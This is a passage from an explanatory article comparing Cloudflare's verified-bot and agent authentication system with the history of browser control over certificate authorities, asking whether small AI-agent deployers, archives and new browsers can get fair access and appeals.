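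Apple had introduced something similar a year earlier with much less opposition. Websites can accept its Private Access Tokens, announced in June 2022, in place of a CAPTCHA. Apple confirms that a device and its account are in good standing, and another company, at first Cloudflare or Fastly, then issues the token. The site doesn't learn who the user is, and Apple doesn't learn which site the user is visiting.

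The reaction was probably milder partly because people without a token still get a CAPTCHA. But CAPTCHAs are becoming less dependable as AI models get better at solving them. If sites stop offering them, tokens could go from being a convenience to being required for entry. Ben, who runs an agent on his own computer, couldn't get one without an Apple device. Mozilla's proposals for PACT are meant to avoid this dependence on approved devices.

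### How browsers limited certificate authorities

Two things limited the power of certificate authorities over the web. That power once seemed likely to last, because a site needs a certificate from one of them to offer encrypted connections.

Browser makers decide which authorities their browsers trust, and they have removed some that failed. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates for Google's sites, among others. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt within weeks. In 2017, Google and Mozilla announced that they would phase out trust in certificates from Symantec, one of the largest authorities, after it repeatedly failed to follow the rules. Since 2018, Chrome has also required new certificates to appear in public logs, where domain owners can look for false ones.

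The other limit was competition from Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015 and issues free certificates automatically to anyone who can show control of a domain. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 40% at that time to more than 80% in 2020. Free certificates were partly responsible, but browsers had also started to warn people about unencrypted sites.

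These changes moved much of the power to the browser makers. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla now keep the main lists of trusted certificate authorities, and an authority that Chrome doesn't trust will struggle to sell certificates. But the arrangement is fairly safe for websites, because issuing a certificate for a domain requires no judgement about the site's conduct. A site that has a dispute with one authority can get a certificate from another, and every major browser will accept it.

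An agent's deployer has no such alternative. The airline chose Cloudflare, so approval from Akamai won't get the assistant past Cloudflare's filter. Cloudflare also judges how a bot behaves, which is harder to check from outside than whether somebody controls a domain. Free, automatic credentials like those from Let's Encrypt would help a small developer prove who they are, but wouldn't oblige anyone to admit their agent.

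### Are sites free to choose?

Cloudflare's answer to its critics, which Laxman gives in *BotBase for Operators*, is that each site owner makes the final decision about what traffic to allow. Even owners on the free plan can set separate rules for search, agents and training, and a site can move to another provider. Cloudflare also has less influence outside its own network. Google's John Mueller has said that the labels Cloudflare invented for sites to state their preferences about AI have no effect on any crawler or language model.

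Owners do have this freedom, but many don't use it. In June 2024, before Cloudflare offered one-click blocking, AI bots visited about 39% of the million most popular sites on its network, but only 2.98% blocked or challenged them. Some owners presumably didn't mind the bots, but others may not have known about them or how to stop them. If owners are equally passive now, Cloudflare's default will determine whether bots can access most new sites. The default for agents currently covers only pages with advertising on domains that recently joined Cloudflare, so it probably wouldn't keep Ana's assistant away from most airlines' booking pages.

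A wider worry is that access will depend on a handful of large companies even if no single one dominates. Writing about PACT, Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* suggests that gatekeeping could shift from individual sites to platforms, browsers and infrastructure providers. Some groups would have more trouble than others:

| Who | Likely difficulty |
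|---|---|
| A student with a travel assistant | Can submit it to BotBase without charge, but has to keep its details current and gets no special attention if something goes wrong |
| Ben, who runs an agent at home | Has no company or domain to register, and would give up his anonymity if he got one |
| The maker of a new browser | Few people use it, so its traffic may look suspicious to software trained on Chrome and Safari |
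| A web archive | Reproduces whole pages, which Cloudflare's rule for Verified bots forbids |

The archive's difficulty may be an oversight. Cloudflare's older list of categories includes archives, with the Internet Archive as an example, and sites can still use that category in their rules. The new classification lists eleven kinds of behaviour, but not archiving. Read literally, the ban on full reproduction would exclude an archive, because its job is to keep full copies. Cloudflare also concedes that its system of passing on trust may not reach beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

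### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Several competing lists would be the closest equivalent to several certificate authorities. Cloudflare has proposed a simple format for such lists, a text file of links to deployers' key directories. Anyone can maintain and host one, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*, so a university could publish a list of research agents. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* listing from December 2025 still showed the format as an individual submission. The main obstacle is that a list helps an agent only if sites or their filtering companies choose to use it. If Cloudflare let site owners add outside lists as easily as they switch on its own categories, the university's list could help the agents on it.

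Cloudflare publishes its requirements for bots and gives examples of what will get one removed. Some of the rules are precise, such as the one against adding network addresses that the bot shares with other services. Others, such as the requirement to keep "reasonable request rates", leave a lot to judgement. Cloudflare can also remove a bot because an attacker has taken over its addresses or because its deployer hasn't fixed a security flaw. Those are sensible reasons to suspend a bot, but a small company would need a quick way to get reinstated.

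Bot operators told Cloudflare that applying felt like a "black box", and they used to have to email the support team to find out whether anyone had looked at their application. Since August they have been able to see whether Cloudflare has accepted or rejected a bot, with a reason and steps for fixing the problem. New submissions per year have grown about sevenfold since 2023, so software now does much of the checking. It looks for duplicates and tests whether the bot's signature or list of addresses is valid. If a submission fails, the software marks the problem and passes the submission to Cloudflare's staff.

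Letting applicants correct their applications is a real improvement, but Cloudflare's published rules still don't offer an appeal to anyone outside the company. When Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list, Perplexity could dispute the evidence only in public. Mozilla, by contrast, discusses certificate authorities' failures on a public mailing list, where the authority and outside experts can respond before Mozilla decides. Cloudflare could do something similar for removals that affect many users, though it would have to withhold details that would help bots evade its checks.

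Web Bot Auth makes a deployer's identity portable by letting it use the same key directory everywhere, but the deployer can't yet take its good reputation to another filtering company. Cloudflare is testing a label that intermediaries can pass along with a request, so that a site's decision to allow an operator still applies when the request arrives through another company. The label helps sites recognise the operator, but it doesn't give Akamai access to the operator's history at Cloudflare.

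A shared record could also make mistakes worse. If every filtering company copied Cloudflare's low rating of Ana's assistant, one error would shut it out of all forty airline sites instead of about eight. Companies that share ratings should also share the evidence and the date, and remove a rating that a deployer has successfully challenged. That requires an appeals process, which would be safer to set up before making reputations portable.
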